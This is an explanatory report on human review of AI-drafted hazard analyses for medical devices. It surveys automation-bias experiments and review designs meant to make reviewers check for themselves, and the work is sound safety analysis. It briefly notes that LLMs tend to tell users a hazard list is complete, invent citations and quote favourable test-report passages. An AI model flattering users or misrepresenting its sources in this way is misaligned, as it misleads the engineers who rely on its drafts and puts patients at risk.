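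The example assumes that reviewers never reject a correct item. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 180 correct items, the analysis loses nine valid entries while the search adds only three, so it lacks 21 items instead of 15. Gangopadhyay and colleagues ask reviewers to record reasons for rejected hazards in particular. This helps because a wrongly rejected row disappears from the table, whereas someone may later question a wrongly accepted row that is still there.

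In practice, nobody knows that the draft has 20 wrong items. The reviewer's record shows 12 corrections and three additions, and it would look the same if the draft had no other errors. The manufacturer can estimate the catch rate only by testing reviewers on material with known errors. The counts also don't reflect severity, and twelve missing causes of a minor delay may matter less than one missing cause of a fatal overdose.

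### The case that review is a weak safeguard

By analogy, human review belongs near the bottom of the ISO 14971 order of preference for risk controls. It relies on a person to notice a wrong item after the tool has produced it, much as a warning label relies on the nurse to read it.

Hospitals use a similar ranking for safety measures. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* uses a three-tier version that puts training, policies and procedures in the least effective tier. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, four hospital teams proposed 42 risk controls, and 35 of them were administrative, a class the study labels "weak action". One higher-ranked control was prescribing software that required a pharmacist to check each prescription before release. The study classed it as an engineering control, although a person still did the check.

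A manufacturer can move its review up the order in the same way, by having the software keep each item out of the risk management file until a named person has decided on it. This ensures that the person makes a decision, but not that they open the test report first, and the evidence that people defer to machine output is a reason to doubt that they will.

Part of the review is a value judgement rather than a check for errors, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on how people value harm and benefit. ISO acknowledges that stakeholders can differ on this, and that their view of a risk can depend on their culture or on whether exposure seems involuntary. The manufacturer, as one stakeholder, makes the judgement about its device and is ultimately legally responsible for meeting the regulations. An LLM can argue persuasively for either side, but it cannot be held responsible for the decision.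 Westergård adds a practical reason to keep people involved: they need to understand and discuss risks in order to commit to reducing them.

Once the risk management plan contains a risk chart, a tool can look up whether a risk scored "remote" and "minor" falls in the acceptable zone. Value judgements are needed to set the criteria, weigh benefits against risks, and decide whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. Scoring can also require value judgements, such as whether a painful shock counts as "minor". These decisions have to stay with people even if future tools make very few factual errors.

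However, the value argument does not improve the catch rate. For wrong and missing items, the comparison with a warning label is fair, so manufacturers should first use measures that depend less on reviewers' attention. They can restrict the tool to approved documents, block items without a source, or have people analyse the device before seeing a draft.

### When to use AI only as a critic

In this last arrangement, people write the analysis and the AI tool looks for gaps in it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares this arrangement with three others using a mathematical model, which assumes that analysts alone find 85% of the safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%.

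| Arrangement | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, a person checks | 68% |
| People draft, AI handles only formatting and similar tasks | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| A person drafts, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

In the first arrangement, the final share is what the AI finds plus what the reviewer adds:

Q = q + (1 − q) × r

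Here q is the AI's share, 0.65, and r is the chance that the reviewer finds an issue the AI missed. Siddique starts from the analyst's normal 0.85 and multiplies it by four factors: 0.8 because the draft narrows the reviewer's thinking, 0.3 for the effort left after checking the draft, 0.7 because reviewers drop some findings that the AI did not share, and 0.6 because managers allow less time. This makes r about 0.09 and Q 0.68, so a reviewer would add almost nothing to the draft.

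Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison is also uneven because the 90% figure assumes that the person drafting has full time, while the reviewer of the AI draft loses 40% of theirs. If the drafter lost the same proportion of time and their share fell from 85% to 51%, the formula would give about 67%, no better than checking an AI draft. The model also assumes that reviewers keep every valid AI finding, and it does not count wrong items. It supports having people draft first only where the manufacturer protects the time they need.

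That time is best spent where a missing item could cause serious harm and the team has little to compare a draft with, as with a new type of device. It is also worth spending when the tool lacks the relevant documents, because the draft will then be generic but may still shape how everyone who reads it approaches the analysis. An AI draft is easier to justify for a small change to an established device with a thorough file, because reviewers can compare the draft with what they already know.

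Sharpton and colleagues warn that LLMs tend to agree with their users, which is especially harmful when a user wants criticism. An engineer who asks "Is this hazard list complete?" may just get a yes. It is better to ask for specific omissions, such as ways the pump could harm a patient at home that the list doesn't cover. If the LLM finds none, that isn't evidence that the list is complete. The LLM may also stay within the categories of the human draft. Running it once without the draft may produce a different breakdown of the device.

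The critic's proposals are still candidate items and need the same review as any others. In the radiotherapy planning study, the team had to discard more than half of the models' proposals.

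## Why reviewers accept wrong machine output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or fails to report, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first studied it among pilots and later among doctors, nurses and radiologists who used computerised aids. People usually perform better with such an aid than without one, but when the aid is wrong, some make mistakes they would not have made alone. Someone reviewing an AI-drafted hazard list for an infusion pump can make the same kind of mistake, and it may take years for a complaint to reveal it.

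### Commission errors and omission errors

The standard definition of automation bias comes from Mosier and colleagues. It covers commission errors, in which a person follows machine output that is wrong, and omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition in full.

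A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting a wrong item in a risk analysis, such as a low occurrence rating of 2 for a pump's worn seal when the complaint files show frequent leaks. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a missing item, such as a row for a nurse entering the wrong dose, because the draft seems complete.

When the tool also comments on its own draft, the type of reviewer error predicts less reliably whether an item will be wrong or missing. If the tool flags a valid row as a duplicate and the reviewer deletes it, that commission error produces a missing item. If the tool highlights rows with weak support but not a row with an invented citation, a reviewer who checks only the highlighted rows makes an omission error and lets a wrong item through. Reviewers can trust flags and highlights too much, since these are also machine output.

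How often people accept wrong machine output (commission errors) is a poor guide to how often they miss what it leaves out (omission errors). *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes a 1997 aviation study in which the omission rate was 55% and the commission rate was zero, while two other studies found commission errors more common. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that reviewers who are good at rejecting wrong items will also notice missing ones.

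Not every accepted error comes from automation bias. A reviewer who knows nothing about seals might have made the same mistake without the draft. Researchers separate the two causes by including a comparison group without the aid, or by recording each person's answer before and after seeing the advice. Goddard considers the second method the clearest. It counts "negative consultations", in which someone has the right answer, consults the aid and changes to a wrong one.

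### Why people stop checking

One explanation is that people move their attention elsewhere. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and proposes that attention explains both automation bias and complacency. Complacency, which is poor monitoring of a machine that normally works, occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. A risk reviewer who is also finishing a test report has good reason to spend less effort on the part that the tool seems to have done already. This saves time and does no harm as long as the draft is right.

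Reviewers may also accept wrong output because checking it takes effort. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) suggests that automation bias may depend on how complex it is to verify that the automation is working correctly. In the pump analysis, comparing two similar rows takes seconds, but checking a value for P1 means finding the test report, working out which test is relevant and deciding whether the test conditions resemble real use. If the bias does depend on effort, reviewers will be most likely to defer to the machine on the rows that are hardest to check, including the probability estimates used to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

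Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checked the safety of prescriptions less when they had decision support, and that when the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors. They also cite earlier experiments in which some people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". So even if a log shows that a reviewer opened a test report, the reviewer may not have taken in what it said.

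Anchoring is a third explanation. People who see a proposed answer tend to adjust from it instead of working the problem out themselves, so a reviewer shown "Severity: 4" may ask whether 4 is reasonable without first considering what injury the shock would cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) applies this idea to clinicians who work with AI. Some form their own hypotheses first and treat the output as one piece of evidence, while others anchor on the output and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale and has not tested them.

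Reviewers who form an opinion before seeing the AI's output may still be influenced by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, then saw an AI assessment and could revise their answers. They changed some ratings because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they kept a rating but became more or less confident in it, the main reason was trust in the AI, and they may not have looked at the image again.

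The last explanation is that most output is good, so reviewers rarely see errors. Goddard reports several studies in which people monitored a highly reliable but imperfect aid less well, and some in which a less reliable aid kept them more alert. But when reliability fell too low, which one study put at below 70%, performance suffered or people stopped using the aid. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once or are near the end of a shift.

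If reviewers relax at all when a manufacturer buys a better tool, errors will fall by a smaller percentage in the reviewed analysis than in the draft. In the earlier pump example, the first reviewer caught 60% of 20 wrong items and left eight. Suppose a new version of the tool produces only ten wrong items, but the reviewer has come to trust it and now catches 20% of them. Eight wrong items still remain. These catch rates are invented, and real reviewers may not relax this much.

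### What wrong advice does to clinical decisions

Goddard's thesis contains a systematic review that was also published as a journal article, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). Four of the healthcare studies in the review were similar enough to combine. In three, clinicians interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's reading. In the fourth, healthcare professionals looked for errors in orders for children's drug infusions.

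When the computer's output was wrong, people who had seen it made the corresponding error in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) among people who had not seen it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Most of the wrong decisions in the advised group were probably errors people would have made anyway, and only the difference between the groups measures bias.

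That difference can still affect patients. In one of the ECG studies, 17 of 56 trainee doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who read the ECG without it. In the infusion study, nurses preferred the computer-generated orders to handwritten ones but were not necessarily better at finding errors in them.

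Four other studies counted negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a right answer to a wrong one after using the aid, and found them in 6% to 11% of cases. The aids still helped overall. In one study, doctors changed from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although 7% of answers changed from right to wrong. Goddard notes that such papers often reported these changes incidentally, without a control group.

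In risk management, improving one row does not compensate for losing a serious hazard from another, so the positive net effect in these results does not by itself justify using AI drafts.

In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. Each case contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In three cases the software gave correct alerts, in three it gave none, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The instructions stated that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that students should always check them against the drug reference on the prescribing screen.

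| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The column of missed drugs shows that correct alerts prevented most of the omission errors. When the alerts were wrong, students missed more dangerous drugs than they did with no help, even though the patient notes and the drug reference contained everything they needed.

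These figures may overstate the effect of a missing alert alone, because every case with a missed drug also had a false alarm. A student who had just dealt with the false alarm may have felt that the check was complete. Similarly, a reviewer who finds an obviously wrong row in a risk analysis may stop looking too soon. A further limitation is that the participants were students, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing.

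Two experiments with breast scans involved professional readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists reading mammograms with AI suggestions. Sánchez's review reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong.

The other experiment is the closest parallel to a missing item. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark cancers. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers on these scans less often and for less time. This fits the attention account, because the readers saw less of the evidence rather than weighing it and then siding with the AI.

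### Experiments with LLM output

Most of these aids gave an alert, a mark on an image or a short reading. LLMs produce fluent text that a person edits or approves. Two experiments from 2025 tested how doctors respond to this kind of text.

Biro and colleagues ran the study that most resembles the review of a draft. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors sufficiently, so only 25% to 35% succeeded, although all were qualified to give the advice themselves.

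The physicians received only AI-generated drafts, so the experiment did not measure how many of the same errors they would have missed in a colleague's draft. Some of the misses may have been due to ordinary poor proofreading. The error reaches the manufacturer's file either way, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a warning about AI does little for someone who would have overlooked the error in any text.

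Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had already received such a warning. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients.

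| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages include the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors had no effect on those cases, the loss in reasoning score on the other three was about 28 points, twice the average loss. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

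However, both groups in the trial had AI advice, so the difference between them reflects both the help that good advice gave one group and the harm that bad advice did to the other. Without a third group working alone, nobody can tell whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done unaided. The prescribing experiment had such a group, which makes it better evidence of harm even though its participants were students.

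In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. They were more confident with the aid switched on, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .058). A reviewer's stated confidence in a risk analysis is not evidence that the analysis is right.

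Sánchez cautions that although large randomised trials show that AI helps detect disease in images, the evidence that reliance on AI impairs performance comes from single studies or studies with weak designs. These studies suggest hypotheses to test but do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

### Expertise, workload and trust

People who know the subject are generally less likely to accept wrong machine output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. The table shows the share of readings of these scans with the lowest possible suspicion rating.

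| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally good at recognising these scans as normal. The inexperienced readers could do the task but abandoned their judgement when the AI disagreed. With only 30 readings in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites similar findings, in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI output more often.

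Goddard's review includes exceptions, such as experienced users who still showed the bias. It also distinguishes experience of the subject from experience of the tool, which can have the opposite effect. In one study, people who knew an aid well monitored it less closely. By this reasoning, the best-placed reviewer knows a great deal about infusion pumps and is not yet used to the drafting tool, but that reviewer will become used to it over time.

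A reviewer's expertise also varies from row to row, in ways that job title and years of service do not show. An electrical engineer may know a lot about the hazard of a live housing but little about the hazard of a relative changing the dose at home. Goddard describes reliance as a trade-off between trust in the aid and confidence in oneself, and reports that doctors accepted advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. The engineer is therefore most likely to defer to the machine on the subjects where they are least able to spot an error.

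The evidence on workload is more mixed than safety guidance often implies. Goddard cites studies in which heavy workloads or time pressure seemed to increase reliance, but also one in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because people inspected the data more closely. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, some cases had eight drugs to prescribe instead of three, and some required the student to stop partway through and calculate a dose. Neither change affected automation bias significantly. However, the students missed 79% of the dangerous drugs even in the simplest cases with wrong alerts, so there was little room for the miss rate to rise in harder ones. Eight drugs are also far fewer than the 200 rows of a risk analysis, so a long table could still increase reliance. Reducing the reviewer's workload may not be enough, though, because the experiment shows that people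 can defer to a machine even when the task is short and uninterrupted.

### Studies without the bias, and distrust of correct output

Some studies in Goddard's review looked for automation bias and found none. In one, the computer's false alarms on medical images were unlike the mistakes human readers make, so the readers dismissed them easily. Reviewers of AI-drafted risk analyses can dismiss some errors just as easily. The radiotherapy planning team, for example, could immediately reject a failure involving MRI scans because their tool did not support them. A citation with the wrong section number for a real guideline is harder to spot because it looks like a correct one.

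*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, also reported no sign of the bias. Some specialists saw patients whom an LLM chatbot had helped to prepare for the consultation. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, they did hardly better than chance. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the LLM's content.

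The study is good evidence that the chatbot did not change the notes in any consistent way. It is weaker evidence about error detection, because the analysis compared notes with and without the chatbot, not the doctors' responses to right and wrong output. Doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. Still, the study is a useful warning against assuming that doctors in practice behave exactly like volunteers in a simulation.

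People can also underuse correct output. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to work with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians using it may have scored lower because they distrusted it, or because they prompted it less effectively than the researchers did.

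A good reviewer must accept correct items as well as reject wrong ones. Someone who rejected every candidate item would catch every wrong one but leave the manufacturer with no analysis. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could lead them to reject more valid items, so a manufacturer needs to know how many valid items they reject as well as how many wrong ones they accept.

### How far the findings apply to risk analysis

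None of these experiments asked engineers to review an AI-drafted hazard analysis. In the studies of AI-assisted risk analysis, neither Nair and colleagues nor Westergård planted known errors, so their results cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch. Siddique's figures for how a draft affects the reviewer are assumptions. The case for expecting automation bias in risk analysis therefore rests on how similar the work is to the tasks in the experiments.

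Reviewers of a risk analysis may have less time for each decision than doctors do, even though the analysis can take weeks and a doctor answering messages between appointments has only minutes. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient. At that rate, reviewing a 200-row risk table would take about 42 hours. If the manufacturer schedules only a four-hour afternoon for the same table, the reviewer has 72 seconds per row.

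Reviewing as a team may help less than people expect. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Pilots in a crew have similar training and watch the same instruments, whereas a risk team may include a nurse, an electrical engineer and a software developer, who should notice different errors. This is a reason to hope that a risk team would do better, though none of these studies tested it. The benefit also depends on each member checking the rows they understand. The dosing rows go unchecked if the engineer assumes that the nurse has checked them and the nurse assumes that the tool has.

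However, reviewers of a risk analysis may defer more to the machine because they have no answer key. No reference book lists the correct P1 for a worn seal in a new pump. The students in the prescribing experiment could look up any drug in a reference one click away, and most still missed the error when the alerts were wrong. If people defer more when checking takes more effort, as Lyell and colleagues suggest, reviewers will probably defer more on probability estimates than on prescriptions. Feedback is also slow, so a reviewer who wrongly approves a low probability may not learn of the mistake until complaints arrive, and by then may have approved several more analyses in the same way.

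When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the radiologists in the eye-tracking study still had it in the image in front of them. A risk reviewer lacks this advantage and can find a missing hazard only by thinking about the pump, its users and its history. A reviewer who knows the device well already has much of that information, but the mammography results can only suggest whether they would use it while reading 200 tidy rows.

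The experiments also included more errors than a good tool might produce. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of the drafts, and Qazi and colleagues planted them in half of the cases in one group. Reviewers of a tool whose drafts are 98% correct would see much longer runs of correct rows and could relax, so they might catch a smaller share of errors than in the experiments. Reviewers would probably become suspicious early if the tool were poor, like the models that produced mostly invalid scenarios in the HAZOP study.

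These differences are too large for a manufacturer to adopt any of the published percentages as its own, but the percentages can still help correct an optimistic plan. At a catch rate of about 30%, the middle of the range in Biro and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 20 wrong items in the pump draft would remain, compared with eight at 60%. A manufacturer that plans on the higher figure should have measured it with its own reviewers. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the accuracy of the advice raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that the catch rate can be improved.

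## Arranging the review so that reviewers check for themselves

Reminding people to check machine output does little by itself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Half of them saw "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions, but they followed wrong instructions as often as the others. Manufacturers therefore have to change the review itself, including the order of the work, who does it and what they see on the screen. Researchers have tested several such changes on students, pilots and online volunteers, but not on engineers reviewing a hazard analysis, so the results are more useful for ruling out weak remedies than for predicting how well a good one will work.

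### Listing hazards before seeing the draft

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In risk analysis, one such step is having reviewers list hazards themselves before they open the AI draft.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of step on 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing functions: they answered first and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they had to click a button to see it.

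| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, seeing its advice made people less accurate, and the forcing functions recovered a little under half of that loss. Across all meals, they made no significant difference to accuracy. Judging from the figures, people with a forcing function did slightly worse when the AI was right, at about 67% correct against 72% without one, so some of the extra doubt was probably misplaced.

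Answering before seeing the tool's answer worked no better than waiting for it or clicking to reveal it. This weakens the case for making reviewers fill in every row themselves before they see the tool's version. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, also urges caution about claims that small nudges have big effects.

The case for having reviewers list hazards before they read the draft is stronger, but for a different reason. The team can compare the reviewers' list with the draft and see what each one lacks. The food experiment did not test this benefit. Its participants chose from about ten ingredients, so the right answer was always in front of them, whereas a reviewer can't see a missing hazard in the draft.

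Participants rated the versions with forcing functions as more complex, and Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that they disliked them. The article also quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes fields may be more willing to tolerate them. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised scores on the full task, which included choosing a replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Scores among the others rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

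Asking reviewers to list hazards before they read the draft fails if they write down a few obvious ones and wait for the draft to supply the rest. Having them go through the use of the device step by step makes it harder to stop at the obvious hazards. For the infusion pump, they could consider filling it, starting it, changing the line, responding to an alarm and cleaning it. They need to list only hazards and hazardous situations, without scores, and should save the list before anyone opens the draft.

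### Working alone before meeting

A second reviewer may add little if both people look at the same screen. In Skitka's experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events, although the gauges and map always had the correct information. On average, participants followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the events, and pairs did no better than individuals. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result in a journal article. A parallel NASA study found that professional pilots in two-person crews also showed the bias, but it did not compare them with pilots flying alone.

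The second student in each pair also had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment shows the limits of adding a second person who is busy and shares the display. Many risk meetings are similar, with one person scrolling through the table while the others answer email. The experiment is weaker evidence about two people who each check the rows separately.

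People may also produce more ideas when they work alone. Skitka cites an earlier study in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone, because people tend to make less effort in a group. This suggests that each member of a risk team should write a separate hazard list before the team combines the lists.

Two people who work separately are not fully independent if both start from the AI's answer. In *Teacher Coaching and Consultation with Active Components*, Dávila Cisneros, Palacios-Serna and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to make a first decision on whether each of 341 publications belonged in their literature review. Two reviewers then re-evaluated every decision and agreed with each other on 93.5% of them. The agreement rate cannot show whether they agreed because both were right or because both followed the LLM. For rows about serious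 harm, at least one reviewer should start from the design documents and see the AI's row only afterwards.

Separate review doubles the checking time. It also loses its value if the most senior person speaks first and the others change their answers, so reviewers should record their decisions before they meet. They can then spend the meeting on the rows where they disagree.

Requiring a signature may not make reviewers more careful, because the evidence that accountability improves performance is mixed. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' 1998 study of pilots in high-tech cockpits, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation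 bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also linked the benefit to whether people perceived themselves as accountable. However, Wilkins's thesis on accountability and automation cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability improved performance.

A signature box alone is a weak way to get reviewers to check for themselves. A manufacturer could instead tell them that they will have to explain to a colleague how they checked a few rows of the risk analysis, without saying which rows. This would take perhaps half an hour per review. It would fail if the colleague accepted "it looked reasonable" as an explanation.

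### Who should review, and how many rows at a time

Reviewers' expertise varies from row to row, so the manufacturer should decide who is competent to review each one. A practical test is whether the person could have written the row without the tool and can name the evidence that would change its score. If nobody on the team passes for a row, the manufacturer needs to bring in someone who does, such as a nurse who uses infusion pumps.

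Reviewers also need to know how people go wrong with such tools. In Skitka's experiment, the only remedy that worked was teaching students about both kinds of automation bias and how to prevent them. These students followed, on average, 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the standard training. Students who were simply told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement.

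The training did not reduce the number of missed events, so a separate search for missing items is still needed. Training may not be enough to help reviewers catch wrong items either. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had also been trained, and they still scored much lower when the advice was flawed.

None of these experiments provides a safe number of rows per session, so it is better to work out the number from how long a proper check takes. The manufacturer can pick ten varied rows and time someone opening every source and tracing every causal chain.

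If this takes an average of five minutes per row, a 90-minute session covers 18 rows, and one person needs about 11 sessions for the 200-row pump analysis. At two sessions a day, that is nearly six working days. If the project plan allows only one afternoon, shortening the sessions will not help, and the manufacturer has to find more time or check some rows less thoroughly. When two people review the table, one can start from the last row so that they are not both tired when they reach the same rows.

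### What the screen should show

Explanations help when they make an error quicker to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) asked people to find the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route, either as a coloured line on the maze or as written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

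The coloured line made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, but only in the largest mazes, where finding the route unaided took the most effort. The written directions were no better than no explanation. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong exit.

An LLM's paragraph on why a worn seal should be rated "Occurrence: 2" is like the written directions, because the reviewer must work through it and then compare it with something else. Sharpton and colleagues warn that visible reasoning may even encourage unwarranted trust in the output. A better screen would place the relevant passage of the test report beside the row, with the document's version number and a link to the full text. The reviewer needs the full text because the tool might select a favourable sentence and leave out the test conditions.

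The colour change is harder to imitate, since the researchers knew where the walls were, but nobody knows in advance where the errors in a new risk analysis are. Software can still mark errors it can detect with certainty, such as a cited document that does not exist or a quotation that does not appear in its cited source.

Uncertainty flags have a weaker record. One version of the food experiment displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone. According to Sharpton and colleagues, LLMs also give no reliable signal that separates accurate output from invention. Reviewers can use flags to decide where to look first, but they should check the unflagged rows just as carefully. Making the tool write "no source found" when it has no evidence for a field is more useful, although it may still invent an entry in the right format.

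Each row should start as "undecided", because a row that starts as "accepted" can enter the risk management file without anyone having read it. This adds one click per row, and it fails if the screen also has an "accept all" button or if reviewers click through without reading. To make clicking through harder, the form can include a field for a detail that the tool has not supplied, such as the number of seals in the leak test.

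Some designers go further and ask the reviewer questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks. Three of the five contained a planted error. Before making a final judgement, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and the rest did neither.

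In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the group that answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group that answered no questions. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, questions about assumptions were associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no questions (odds ratio 0.45). This contradicts their main conclusion that questions about assumptions are the most effective, so the study gives manufacturers no firm reason to add them.

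The 2026 trial of behavioural nudges is more encouraging. In it, physicians saw cues about the accuracy of an LLM's advice. To give reviewers similar cues, a manufacturer would have to measure how accurate its tool is on different kinds of rows in the risk analysis.

Reviewers also respond to what they gain from checking. In another maze experiment, with 114 people, Vasconcelos et al. paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. A company that praises reviewers for finishing early gives them less reason to check. But it should not reward them for each row they reject, because that would give them a reason to reject valid hazards.

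### Using a second model to criticise the draft

A second model can compare the draft with its sources and flag doubtful rows before a person sees them. Sharpton and colleagues recommend using a model from a different provider, because models tend to favour their own output. They regard agreement between models as weak evidence that a claim is accurate, and disagreement as a sign that someone should verify it.

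The second model should therefore be able to add checks but not remove any. If it flags the P1 for the worn seal as doubtful, the reviewer has a reason to open the test report early. The row still needs its normal check if the model flags nothing. Running the model costs little, but a person has to look into each flag, and many may be wrong.

The main danger is that reviewers treat a lack of objections from the second model as clearance. One way to prevent this is to hide the model's comments on a row until the reviewer has decided on it. Mechanical comments, such as those on empty fields or identical rows, can appear from the start because they save time and involve little judgement.

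### Comparing two complete arrangements

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Germany has built a tool in which the AI drafts first and an engineer has to review its work at set points. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* divides the workflow into three phases:

1. The engineer writes a short description of the system. The tool derives a set of requirements from it, which the engineer corrects before going on.
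2. The tool uses the corrected description and standard hazard categories to propose hazards in a fixed format. The engineer removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list.
3. The tool proposes values for severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and avoidability. It uses them to calculate a safety integrity level, a grade for how dependable a protective function has to be.

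The checkpoint in the first phase is valuable because it comes before anything depends on the description. If the tool's description wrongly limits the pump to hospital use, the engineer can correct one sentence instead of searching 200 rows for the effects of the error. The fixed format also makes rows easier to compare than long paragraphs would be.

However, at every checkpoint after the initial description, the engineer sees the tool's answer before giving their own, so anchoring remains possible. The published workflow also has no separate review between the proposed scores and the calculated safety integrity level. A medical device manufacturer that adopted the workflow would need to add this review and replace the safety integrity level with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

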